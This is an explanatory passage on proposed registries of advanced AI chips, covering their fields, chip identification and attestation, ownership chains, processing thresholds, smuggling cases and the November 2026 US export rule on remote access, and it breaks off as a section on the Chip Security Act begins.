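# Registries of advanced AI chips: recording who owns them and where they are before any restriction is needed

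## What a chip registry is and why some want one early

A chip registry records each AI chip's identity, owner and location, along with its transfers between owners. Governments and companies already keep parts of such a record. Since 2023, several researchers who study how states and firms might regulate AI have proposed a full one. Some want it to help enforce existing export rules. Others want it running before any government decides to limit AI development, because chips are easier to record when they leave the factory than to find years later.

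### How a chip reaches its owner

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor for the calculations that train and run AI models. The best-known examples are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, such as the H100, and Google's TPUs. Some gaming cards are about as powerful, but they exchange data with one another too slowly for the largest jobs. Training a leading model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, and the model is too big for the memory of a few chips. Developers therefore spread the work across many chips in a data centre, and the chips exchange partial results for weeks or months.

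The number of chips this takes has grown quickly. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) described hundreds or thousands working at once. The research group Epoch AI now counts in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed by that of an H100, so one of Google's newer TPUs counts as about 2.3. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI could use roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Anthropic 1.2 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. That capacity covers research and serving customers as well as training. By Epoch AI's count, the record for the largest AI data centre rose from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025, and it has doubled about every seven months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) projected that the largest training run two years later could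 use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

An advanced AI chip passes through several companies before anyone trains a model on it. A designer such as Nvidia sends its design to a foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. A packaging firm cuts the wafers into dies and joins each die with its memory to make a finished chip. A server maker mounts several chips in one machine. The machine then goes, sometimes through a distributor, to a data-centre operator, which may take weeks or months to install it. Years later, the owner may sell the hardware, directly or through a reseller.

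Few firms work at the start of this chain. TSMC made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, can build. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories in the world that could make chips with small enough features.

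Chip design is also concentrated, though less than when the first registry proposals appeared. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of sales estimates, shows that Nvidia supplied about 66 percent of the computing power shipped by the five largest designers in the last quarter of 2025. Google supplied about 22 percent, and AMD, Amazon and China's Huawei supplied the rest. On these figures, a registry could cover 97 percent of new computing power with just four American companies: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. A registry with only Nvidia and AMD would miss 29 percent, though two years ago it was reasonable to think that those two and perhaps one more seller would be enough.

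The chips are also practical to register. In 2023 the leading ones cost between $10,000 and $40,000 each, according to an article in the magazine Asterisk, and manufacturers already marked them with unique numbers that are fairly hard to remove. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts chips with data, algorithms and trained models, which anyone can copy. A chip is a physical object that an inspector can count and that only one party can hold at a time. The paper also argues that it would be very hard to build a secret factory for untraced "ghost chips" anywhere near the state of the art. However, it leaves open the question of how to add a unique identifier cheaply without damaging the chip.

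Chips become harder to track further down the supply chain. There are more packaging plants than advanced foundries, so Shavit wanted secure, verified transport between each step. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chipmakers often deliver to a server assembler rather than to the company that will run the chips. A designer's sales records may therefore not show which data centre receives them. Even the foundry can be wrong about who its customer is. Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. The owner of the chips is also frequently not the user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use, so a list that recorded only owners would show Microsoft, Amazon or Google where a reader might expect OpenAI or Anthropic. Some data centres also belong partly to outside investors through joint ventures.

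### Who proposed a registry, and for what

Shavit, then at Harvard, wanted a "chip-owner directory" as part of a system for checking that nobody trains a large model in breach of agreed rules. Inspectors would examine a random sample of a company's chips for traces of forbidden training. This would work only if they knew which chips the company had and could rule out a hidden stockpile. Shavit therefore proposed a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held each chip from the factory onwards. If a chip or an unfinished wafer went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible. Owners would report resales and damaged chips, and the inspectors' sampling would also test the directory's accuracy. Because rival states would have to trust the directory, Shavit proposed that an international consortium handle the supply-chain work, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects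 nuclear sites for its members.

The *Asterisk* article, whose author worked at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, presented the same idea to a general audience in 2023. It describes the registry as the first of three steps: finding out who owns the chips, then what the owners use them for, then whether the chips stay in countries that enforce the rules. The article points to existing registers of nuclear material, company shares and cars, and argues that tracking chips is not technically difficult because so few producers make them. It says the hard part is coordination and giving people a reason to take part.

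Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald had a narrower and more immediate purpose, which was to help enforce export controls. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022, and it tightened the rules again in November 2026, as Johnson reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Fist and Grunewald's working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), found that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, could not reliably tell where exported chips were supposed to be. It therefore had no record to check their actual locations against. They proposed that BIS pilot a registry with random inspections, covering exported chips but not those that stayed in the United States, and thought a first version might cost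 under $1 million.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues proposed a broader version of the idea, which they called an "international AI chip registry". Producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer to a ledger. Auditors would use the ledger to detect diversion, the movement of a chip to a place or user that its export terms forbid, and to assign liability for it. The group also wanted governments to see how much computing power each actor holds. They were the most openly hesitant of the early proponents. They disagreed among themselves about which of their policy ideas were desirable, and they wrote that questions of privacy and of misuse by oppressive governments needed answers before anyone set up a registry.

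In April 2024 Deric Cheng of Convergence Analysis, an AI policy research group, examined what the United States could do alone to set up a chip registry. Cheng's report, which the group summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum, found clear American precedents for making manufacturers register their products and report transfers, but none for making two foreign companies report a sale to each other. The US government could try to compel foreign companies to report by threatening to cut them off from American supply chains, but Cheng expected allies to object to the surveillance. The registry was meant both to improve export enforcement immediately and to lay a foundation for later rules on computing power.

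The most recent proposals start from a treaty. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, asked how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement to limit AI. Under their low-technology option, countries would declare their data centres, count the chips, keep an updated registry and admit inspectors. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, wanted a "Compute Pause Button", a means of halting large training runs altogether. Chip factories would report how many chips they make and where they send them, and a separate chain-of-custody system would follow each finished chip through its later owners.

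These purposes require different lists. An agency hunting smugglers needs a record of the chips that went abroad. Inspectors verifying a limit on training need a record of every large holding, including those of domestic companies that have broken no rule and of foreign governments that may not want their chips counted.

### Keeping a list before there is a rule

A standby registry is a chip registry that is kept up to date while no restriction on owning or using the chips depends on it. Reporting can still be compulsory. If a cloud company sold 4,000 used chips to a university, for example, the two would complete the sale and then report the chips' identifiers, the new owner and the new address, whereas under a licensing system they would have to wait for permission first.

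Fist and Grunewald's registry is not a standby registry in this sense, since it would serve a restriction already in force. Shavit comes closer, listing better tracking of chip sales among the steps that governments could take now in case a fuller system "proved necessary". Scher and Thiergart put tracking existing chips on a short list of measures that have to begin well before anyone needs them. The reasoning behind an early start can be set out like this:

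1. Governments may need to restrict large-scale AI training, or possession of the chips for it, at short notice.
2. Finding chips that nobody recorded is slow, and some will never turn up.
3. Recording who owns a chip intrudes on the owner far less than controlling what the owner does with it.
4. Governments should therefore begin recording now and keep the list current, whether or not a restriction ever follows.

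The first premise is a judgement about AI more than about chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues rely on a forecast that leading developers could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. Shavit, like Scher and Thiergart, claims only that governments may come to want such limits and that the means of checking compliance take time to prepare.

The second premise has more evidence, most of it from smuggling. In October 2023 Fist and Grunewald guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, perhaps the low thousands, would reach China that year. For 2024 they estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China...* (2025). Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together. The wide range for 2024 suggests that nobody has a count. Still, smugglers are the hardest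 case, and they would not file honest reports to a registry, so at best it would show the last holder who reported honestly.

Most chips are much easier to find. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and a government could ask them where it is. The other 29 percent is a stronger reason to start early. Epoch AI estimates that all sales up to that date totaled roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, so the remainder is nearly 6 million, more than three times what OpenAI was using. Some of those belong to Chinese companies, and an American registry might never cover them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, chips shipped in the last two years also make up a large majority of the total. If growth continues at that pace, a two-year delay would leave most of the world's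 computing power unregistered.

On the third premise, Cheng reasoned that a registry "does not create or enforce any specific restrictions" and so would not slow innovation by itself. Sastry and colleagues observe that governments already track many ordinary transactions. An American business that receives more than $10,000 in cash must report it to the tax authorities, and a single AI chip can cost more than that.

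One objection to an early registry is that it may never be needed, because governments may never agree to limit AI or may not have to. Scher and Thiergart accept that a treaty could prove unnecessary if the United States keeps its lead through export controls and strong security, though it might then want domestic rules, which a registry could also support. Another objection is that chips may stop being the right thing to track. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, better algorithms were cutting the computing power needed for a given level of ability about threefold a year, so a model that required 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have required about 1,000 in 2024. Developers are also learning to split training across distant sites, which makes small holdings matter more. A registry built around a few large owners could therefore be accurate and still miss the activity that worries people. The counterargument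 is that whoever has the most chips will probably still build the most capable models, even if fewer chips are needed to reach a given level of ability.

The other opposing premise is that a registry without legal powers may achieve nothing. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who support a registry more strongly than most, say that tracking without legal force is inadequate, as are laws without tracking. This objection applies especially to a standby registry, because while no restrictions depend on its entries, an owner loses little by filing late or inaccurately, and a legislature has little reason to pay for inspections. Penalties for failing to report would help and need not limit how anyone uses a chip, but a government would have to enforce them for years with no visible result.

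People also dispute whether recording is so mild. Cheng's report says in the same passage that a registry would make later restrictions more feasible, such as caps on an organisation's computing power. That is why supporters want one, but someone who distrusts the government that would impose the caps could accept Cheng's analysis and oppose the registry because of it.

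## What a registry must record

How much a registry intrudes on owners, and how it could later be used, depends on what each entry contains. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose logging each chip's serial number, ownership history, location and declared use, plus every transfer between organisations or across borders. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes mandatory reports of possession, transfer and decommissioning. Declared use is the hardest of these to keep current, since a cloud company's chips may do a different job every hour. Ownership entries need more than a single name, because in several recent cases the company on the invoice did not control the chips, or did not run them.

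### Eight fields

A registry that keeps these roles apart needs eight fields.

| Field | Who knows it | Who would report it | What nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | The designer | The designer, before the chip leaves the packaging plant | Is this the chip on the list, or another one like it? |
| Model and performance | The designer | The designer | How much computing power does a holder have? |
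| Legal owner | Seller and buyer | Both | Who must obey an order or pay a fine? |
| Beneficial owner | The legal owner, and sometimes only its lawyers and bank | The legal owner, with evidence | Do ten small holders answer to one person? |
| Operator | The company running the data centre | The operator | Who can admit an inspector or switch the chip off? |
| Site | The operator, or the warehouse before installation | Whoever holds the chip | Where should an inspector go, and whose law applies there? |
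| Status | The operator, repairer or recycler | Whoever holds the chip | How many of the listed chips could run tomorrow? |
| Dated transfers | Both parties | Both | Who had the chip when it disappeared? |

The chip's designer makes the first entry in the registry, and every later entry depends on it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) therefore recommends random inspections of chip factories to check that no production line is making unregistered chips. Chips should also be registered when they are made rather than when they are sold, because Google and Amazon install many of their own chips in their own data centres without selling them.

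The registry must record the building where each chip is, rather than a company's registered office. It must also cover warehouses where chips wait for installation.

A registry should record each chip's status, especially whether it is in storage or has been scrapped. A chip in storage has no power and cannot answer an electronic check, so "in storage" is the easiest false entry to maintain. If nobody records scrapping, the list keeps growing, and an owner who has sold chips illegally can say that they broke. Someone other than the owner, such as the recycler, should confirm the destruction.

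For each transfer, a registry must record both when the chip changed hands and when the parties reported it. Like Shavit, Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would hold the latest recorded holder responsible for a diverted chip, which gives each company in the chain a reason to watch the next one. That works only if the order of events is on record. If a distributor reports in June that it sold a chip in March, and the chip turned up in China in April, the registry should show that the distributor reported the sale only after the chip had reached China.

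### Telling one chip from another

The old way to identify hardware is a serial number printed on the chip, its board or the server's case. Printing the number costs almost nothing, and an inspector can check it with a torch and a list, but labels come off.

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people, two of them from an American server maker, with conspiring to divert servers to China. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of the maker's servers in 2024 and 2025 and posed as their final user. The conspirators allegedly sent servers on to China in unmarked boxes and filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas. Before a Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras recorded two men preparing the replicas by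 using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. In an earlier case, described in the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, warehouse workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and prepared the chips for export as generic computer parts. An inspector who only checked printed numbers against a list could have approved the replicas and would not have recognised the relabelled chips.

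A device key is much harder to move. It is a secret number inside the chip, which the chip uses to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, explains that Nvidia burns a different private key into the fuses of every H100 and destroys all other copies during manufacture. Each chip also carries a readable identifier. A customer can use it to fetch the chip's certificate, which is Nvidia's signed confirmation that the key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip.

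Attestation uses the key like this:

1. The checker sends the chip a fresh random number of at least 128 bits, so that nobody can replay an old answer.
2. The chip puts that number in a report with measurements of its own firmware and settings.
3. The chip signs the report with a temporary key, which its permanent device key has certified.
4. The checker follows the certificates back to Nvidia, confirms that Nvidia has not revoked any of them, and compares the measurements with the values Nvidia publishes.

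Nvidia built this for customers who want proof that a chip is genuine before they trust it with confidential data. A registry would add one step, looking up the chip's public key to check that its entry lists the right owner and site. The replicas in the warehouse would have failed at once because they contained nothing that could sign.

A valid signature shows only that a particular chip is switched on somewhere and connected. It doesn't show who owns the chip or where it is. A chip in Shenzhen can answer over the internet on behalf of an empty rack in Malaysia, unless the inspector plugs into the machine directly or measures how long the answer takes. A thief who extracted the private key could also impersonate the chip, which Scher and Thiergart call the main security issue for remote location checks.

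One possible remedy is a physical unclonable function, a circuit that derives a chip's identity from tiny, accidental manufacturing differences that are hard to reproduce in another chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that this technique still needs research on security and feasibility. But Ansari rates chip registries as near-term, meaning that they need engineering work and no new science. That seems right, since a registry can start with the keys that chips already have. Nertney describes the H100 as the first GPU for confidential computing, so a registry would have to rely on serial numbers for many older chips.

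Chips are also harder to register because few people buy them one at a time. A typical H100 server has eight on a shared board. Nvidia's newer racks hold more. Tom's Hardware describes an Indonesian installation with about 2,300 chips in 32 racks, or 72 per rack. Invoices, customs forms and stock lists usually count servers or racks. The registry therefore has to record each chip's board, server and rack, so that staff can match a delivery note for 32 racks to 2,304 entries.

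Other parts of the rack have identities too. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers attestation for network cards and switches, and NVIDIA ships the switch tray with its own key. Registering the rack only through its switch would not be enough, because the switch would still pass attestation after someone had removed half the chips.

Even honest warranty repairs change which chips are in a server. If a chip fails and the manufacturer sends a replacement board, the server keeps its printed serial number but now contains eight different device keys. A registry organised by server would not show the change. One organised by chip would show eight chips missing and eight unknown chips in their place, unless the operator reported the swap. Seven of the chips on the failed board may still work, and the repairer may refurbish all eight and send them to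 another customer. A swap therefore needs one report that links the old identities to the new ones, and the registry should keep listing the old chips as "under repair" until someone reuses or destroys them.

### Who owns a chip and who runs it

In the simplest case, one company buys the chips, installs them in its own building and uses them itself, as Meta roughly does. In other cases, these roles are split among several parties. For example, a leasing company may own servers that a cloud company operates in a landlord's building for customers who rent by the hour.

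The Indonesian chips show how long the chain can get. Nvidia sold them to Aivres, a Californian server maker. A company in Jakarta ended up operating them, and INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, rented access to them. Lawyers told the Wall Street Journal that the arrangement was legal, according to Tom's Hardware. In November 2026 the Commerce Department closed the loophole that let Chinese firms rent advanced chips abroad. A registry with all eight fields would have recorded the Jakarta operator but not INF Tech, because it has no field for the operator's customers.

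That omission is defensible for short rentals. Logging every customer of every chip would be an enormous task, and it would turn a list of equipment into a record of who does what with it. As an alternative, Ansari describes "know your customer" rules, which require cloud companies to verify a customer's identity, beneficial ownership, key personnel and stated purpose. The registry would then list the operator, whose own files would list the customer. The omission is harder to defend for long, exclusive rentals. A customer that rents a whole building for three years, as AI developers now do, has most of the practical benefits of ownership, and there is only one contract to report.

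A lease moves chips without changing their owner, so the registry should record it as a dated transfer of possession. A registry updated only when ownership changed would show the leasing company's address for years while the chips ran somewhere else.

Beneficial ownership is the hardest field to fill in truthfully. A beneficial owner is the person or company that ultimately controls the legal owner, and the seller of a chip may never have met them. The Wire China describes a Hong Kong logistics company, Fortune Global, that tried to buy chips through a Texas businessman who later pleaded guilty to smuggling. On paper, one individual owned the whole company, but court documents and other clues pointed to control by a mainland Chinese company. In another case, the Department of Justice alleges that three people falsely named Thai companies as the buyers of servers bound for China. A form would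 not have stopped either scheme, but it would have required someone to make a specific false statement, which is easier to prosecute than saying nothing.

Two Californian companies show a different gap, in which the controlling owner was not hidden. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reported in November that both had Chinese owners. One is RiCloud AI of San Jose, a "preferred partner" of Nvidia. *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (Deutscher, 2026) identifies its parent as Yuxing InfoTech, a company in Shenzhen. Yuxing trades on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so anyone who looked could have found it. *CBS Investigation* (Faisal, 2026) reports that RiCloud became an Nvidia partner about ten weeks after its incorporation, and that Nvidia counts sales to it as domestic US sales in its filings.

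RiCloud also agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese whisky importer. In February, w.media's *Taiwanese whisky company contemplates foray into data centers!* (2026) described the plan as a nonbinding letter of intent. Deutscher now reports that the deal has been signed and is worth $120 million, and that Agencia made a profit of $609,000 last year. If each server has the usual eight chips, the lease covers 2,400 chips. If a registry recorded only the legal owner, the entry for each chip would accurately read "RiCloud AI, San Jose" but would omit both the company in Shenzhen and the whisky importer.

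The other company is Aivres, the seller in the Indonesian chain. It used to be called Inspur, like its Chinese parent, and changed its name after the United States blacklisted companies in the group in March 2023, according to Kommersant's *CBS* (2026). It kept the same offices and staff, Eastern Mirror reports, citing a New York Times investigation. The blacklisting did not cover Aivres, which Asia Times calls a loophole. From April 2024 to February 2026, Aivres exported about $3 billion of servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Southeast Asia. Kommersant names the recipients as Megaspeed and Aolani in Malaysia, which provided cloud services to Alibaba, among others. Aivres makes servers and sells them on, so a registry that listed only the final owner of each chip would omit it. This is a good reason to keep the names of intermediate holders.

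None of this proves a crime. Kommersant notes that the US authorities have not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of any violation, and a sale within California is not an export. The reason to include the field is that officials could have seen the connection when the chips were sold, without waiting for journalists to spend months searching corporate filings.

Whoever writes the rules must also decide how far up a chain of companies to go and how large a stake counts. Many company registers use a threshold of 25 percent of the shares, which five friends can avoid by holding 20 percent each. If someone buys the parent company, the beneficial owner of every chip changes, but no chips move and nobody in the chip trade handles a sale. Owners would therefore have to report changes of control separately and confirm the beneficial owner at intervals, perhaps once a year.

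### Which chips to list

A registry of every processor in the world would be useless, so the rules need a threshold. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

With 16-bit numbers, the chip does half as many operations on numbers twice as long, so its TPP is the same. Multiplying by bit length stops a designer from lowering a chip's score by quoting its speed on longer numbers. The rules also ignore sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros in the calculation. Nvidia advertises double the speed with sparsity, and anyone who used that figure by mistake would get a TPP of 31,664.

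When BIS revised its controls in October 2023, it set the main threshold at a TPP of 4,800. An H100 has more than three times that, and its predecessor, the A100, is just over the threshold at 4,992. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, is also over it, at about 5,300. Nvidia's H20, which it designed for the Chinese market, has a TPP of 2,368. About 6,700 H20s have the same combined TPP as 1,000 H100s, but a registry with a per-chip threshold of 4,800 would include RTX 4090s and leave out all of the H20s. The registry could exempt consumer cards by name and set a lower threshold for data-centre chips.

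The alternative is to count chips in bulk. Scher and Thiergart discuss a threshold of 1 megawatt of power per site, enough for about 1,000 H100s. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a far higher threshold. According to Ansari, it required reports on clusters that had fast networking between the machines and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. That is about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed, or 100,000 at their 16-bit speed. TPP avoids this ambiguity because it includes the bit length.

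Per-site thresholds exempt small businesses but are easy to evade. An owner with ten sites of 900 H100s each has 9,000 chips and reports none. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites of about 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large training run, and conclude that inspectors may need to monitor even relatively small data centres. A per-owner threshold adds the ten sites together, but it depends entirely on the beneficial-owner field, because the same person could put each site in a separate company. Both bulk thresholds are also hard for a chip seller to apply, because it knows which model it is selling but not how many chips the buyer already has or where the buyer will put them.

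The most workable arrangement combines the two. Designers would register every data-centre chip above a modest TPP, using their own production records. Owners and operators would report frequently only if their total holdings passed a second threshold, and small holders would report only sales and scrapping. Sastry and colleagues similarly suggest limiting tracking to certain chips or volumes where individuals have less privacy at stake.

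Some evasion would remain. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* points out that newer methods let developers train on a mixture of hardware, so a company could add older, unregistered chips to a registered cluster and exceed a limit undetected. But training across scattered sites is less efficient and takes more chips in total, which makes it harder to avoid using registered chips if the registry lists most chips.

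### One chip from factory to scrap

The following history shows what the eight fields require for a single H100. The companies and deadlines are invented, and all deadlines are in working days.

| Date | What happens | Who reports, and by when | The entry afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, 4 March | A packaging plant finishes the chip | Nvidia, before it leaves the plant | Device identity; H100, TPP 15,832; owner Nvidia; in storage |
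| 25 March | A server maker in Taiwan buys it and mounts it with seven others | Both companies, within 5 days | Owner: server maker; board and server numbers added |
| 12 May | A leasing company buys the server and sends it to a cloud company's data centre in Ohio | Seller and buyer, within 5 days; the buyer names its beneficial owner | New legal and beneficial owners; operator: cloud company; site: Ohio; in storage |
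| 30 June | The operator switches it on | The operator, within 10 days, with an attestation from the chip | In use |
| Year 3, 9 February | The chip fails and goes to a repair depot | Operator and depot, within 5 days | Site: depot; under repair |
| 20 April | The repaired chip returns to Ohio, in a different server | The operator, within 5 days | Site: Ohio; new server number; in use |
| Year 5, 3 September | The leasing company sells the server to a reseller | Both companies, within 5 days | New owners; operator blank; site: warehouse; in storage |
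| 1 November | A university buys and installs it | Both parties, within 5 days; the university adds an attestation within 10 | Owner and operator: university; in use |
| Year 8, 15 January | The university sends it to a recycler, which shreds it | The university, within 5 days; the recycler certifies destruction within 20 | Scrapped; entry closed but kept |

That makes sixteen reports in just under seven years. Most would cover thousands of chips, since a leasing company that buys 500 servers can send a single file listing 4,000 chip identities.

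Requiring both the seller and the buyer to report a sale exposes false sales. Suppose the reseller reports the November sale, but the university has never heard of it and so doesn't confirm it within five days. The reseller remains the last confirmed holder, and someone can call it soon after the reported sale. If the reseller has set up a fake university to confirm the purchase, the missing attestation is the next warning, five days later.

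The riskiest period is the seven weeks between delivery to Ohio and first use, when the chip is in a box and the registry relies solely on the companies' reports of its location. The Department of Justice alleges that the smugglers with the replica servers diverted real servers worth at least $510 million between late April and mid-May 2025. A quarterly report would have arrived after all of those servers were gone. Even a five-day reporting deadline helps only if someone opens the boxes in storage and inspects the contents.

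## Chip records that governments and companies already keep

As of December 2026, no government has a full chip registry. Chip designers, export officials, data-centre operators and Nvidia's monitoring service each hold part of the information, and the US Congress may soon require more. Most of these records exist for other purposes, such as warranty support or export licensing, and few identify individual chips.

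Chip designers have the best record of which chips exist. Nvidia can recognise each H100 by its device key, and it knows which company it sold the chip to, though not always who bought the finished server. US customs filings cover servers that leave the country, and list the exporter, the recipient, the type of goods, the quantity and the value. But nobody files a US customs form for a server that goes straight from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia. US export rules can still apply to that server, because they extend to foreign-made products that rely on American technology.

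### The BIS rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will get new records from its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so companies must obey it while BIS collects comments and considers changes. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, after an executive order that adopted the term.

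The rule fills a gap that was nearly eighteen years old. In January 2009 BIS published an opinion that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent them in Indonesia. Because the rental needed no licence, BIS had no routine way to learn about it.

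Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. They also need one to transfer the chips between companies within any of those countries. The transfer requirement matters for a registry because the US government would otherwise have no record of a resale from one Malaysian company to another. A standard licence application names the buyer, the intended recipient and the end user, and gives the model, quantity, value and intended use of the goods, but it does not list individual chips. BIS would know that it had approved 500 servers for a company in Johor, but it could not tell from the application whether a server found in Shenzhen was one of them.

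A licence also records a planned shipment, and the exporter may send fewer chips than BIS approved or send them later. BIS can require delivery reports as a condition of the licence, but the licence alone does not show that any chips arrived.

**American buyers.** An exporter does not need a licence for the five countries if the company receiving or using the chips has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. The exporter must instead meet "certain reporting requirements", which the rule's summary does not list. To use the exception, an exporter has to establish at least who the buyer is and where the buyer or its parent has its headquarters. Morrison Foerster notes that the reporting duty falls on whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips, so it could apply to a Malaysian reseller as well as to Nvidia or a server maker.

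These reports could become BIS's closest equivalent to a list of American companies' chips in Southeast Asia. If Microsoft ships 10,000 chips to its own data centre in Johor, BIS should receive a report even though Microsoft did not ask for permission. This resembles a standby registry for five countries, except that the reporting duty exists only because of a restriction.

Read by itself, the exception would seem to apply to RiCloud AI, which has its headquarters in San Jose but a parent in Shenzhen. An older rule should prevent that, because it requires a licence for exports to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The result depends on whether the exporter identifies the parent, and therefore on the beneficial-owner field.

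**Data centres with Chinese customers.** A licence is now necessary, anywhere in the world, when the exporter knows that chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to a significant amount of computing power. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) above 12,000,000. For H100s, that comes to:

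12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

This is about 95 ordinary eight-chip servers, which would fit in one room. The Indonesian installation that INF Tech of Shanghai rented had about 2,300 chips. Even if they were no faster than H100s, their combined TPP would be about 36 million, three times the threshold. The Jakarta operator would now need a licence to continue the arrangement.

The threshold applies only to what Chinese customers can use, so a data centre with 50,000 H100s can rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without a licence. BIS adds together data centres that are "linked", meaning they share resources and workloads as though they were one facility. Ten unlinked sites could each rent 700 chips to Chinese customers, 7,000 in total, and stay below the threshold. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese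 customers, and lists how BIS adds up sites as a key subject for comments.

An operator can also cross the threshold long after buying the chips, by signing up a new customer. The rule covers that change of use and applies to whoever has the chips at the time, including a company that took no part in the original export. Data centres that already had such customers before the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue serving them. If operators comply, BIS will receive information about arrangements that it previously had no power to license. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier deployments of this kind were legal. Some operators may therefore hesitate to apply, because they might be supplying evidence against themselves.

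Chips that run only commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a customer sees, are exempt, but the exemption also comes with a reporting duty, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). This is one of the few current rules that depend on what the chips are used for, and it relies on the company's own account, even though recommender systems and language models can run on the same hardware.

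**Checks on customers.** Exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must find out whether people or companies in China own or control their customers, directly or indirectly. They keep the files themselves, and export rules generally require them to hold records for five years and produce them if BIS asks. These files could be the rule's most valuable product for a registry, because they cover who owns or controls the customer, which is the hardest field to fill. But they are scattered across hundreds of firms, and two firms may reach different conclusions about the same customer.

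The rule also applies at the start of the supply chain. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless the factory or packaging plant can show otherwise, and they have fewer ways to do so when the chip's designer comes from a restricted country. This should make it harder to repeat the scheme in which Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain chips from TSMC. The rule gives the factory a reason to find out who designed a chip, but not where the finished chip goes.

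| Duty under the rule | What the record contains | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for one of the five countries | Model, quantity, parties and intended use | BIS |
| Report on an American buyer | At least the buyer and the basis for the exception | BIS and the exporter |
| Licence for a data centre with Chinese customers | The items, the parties and the intended use | BIS |
| Report on recommender systems | The use that qualifies for the exemption | BIS and the company that reports |
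| Customer checks | Evidence of Chinese ownership or control | Exporters, data centres and chip factories |

The rule's licensing requirements don't cover most of the world. For example, neither a German company buying H100s for its own use in Frankfurt nor the company selling them needs a licence. The Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system, with terms that varied by country, and produced records from many more places. BIS never enforced it, and the November rule formally withdrew it.

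### The Chip Security Act

The rule produces information when someone sells chips or changes how they are used. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would add checks on chips that are already abroad.

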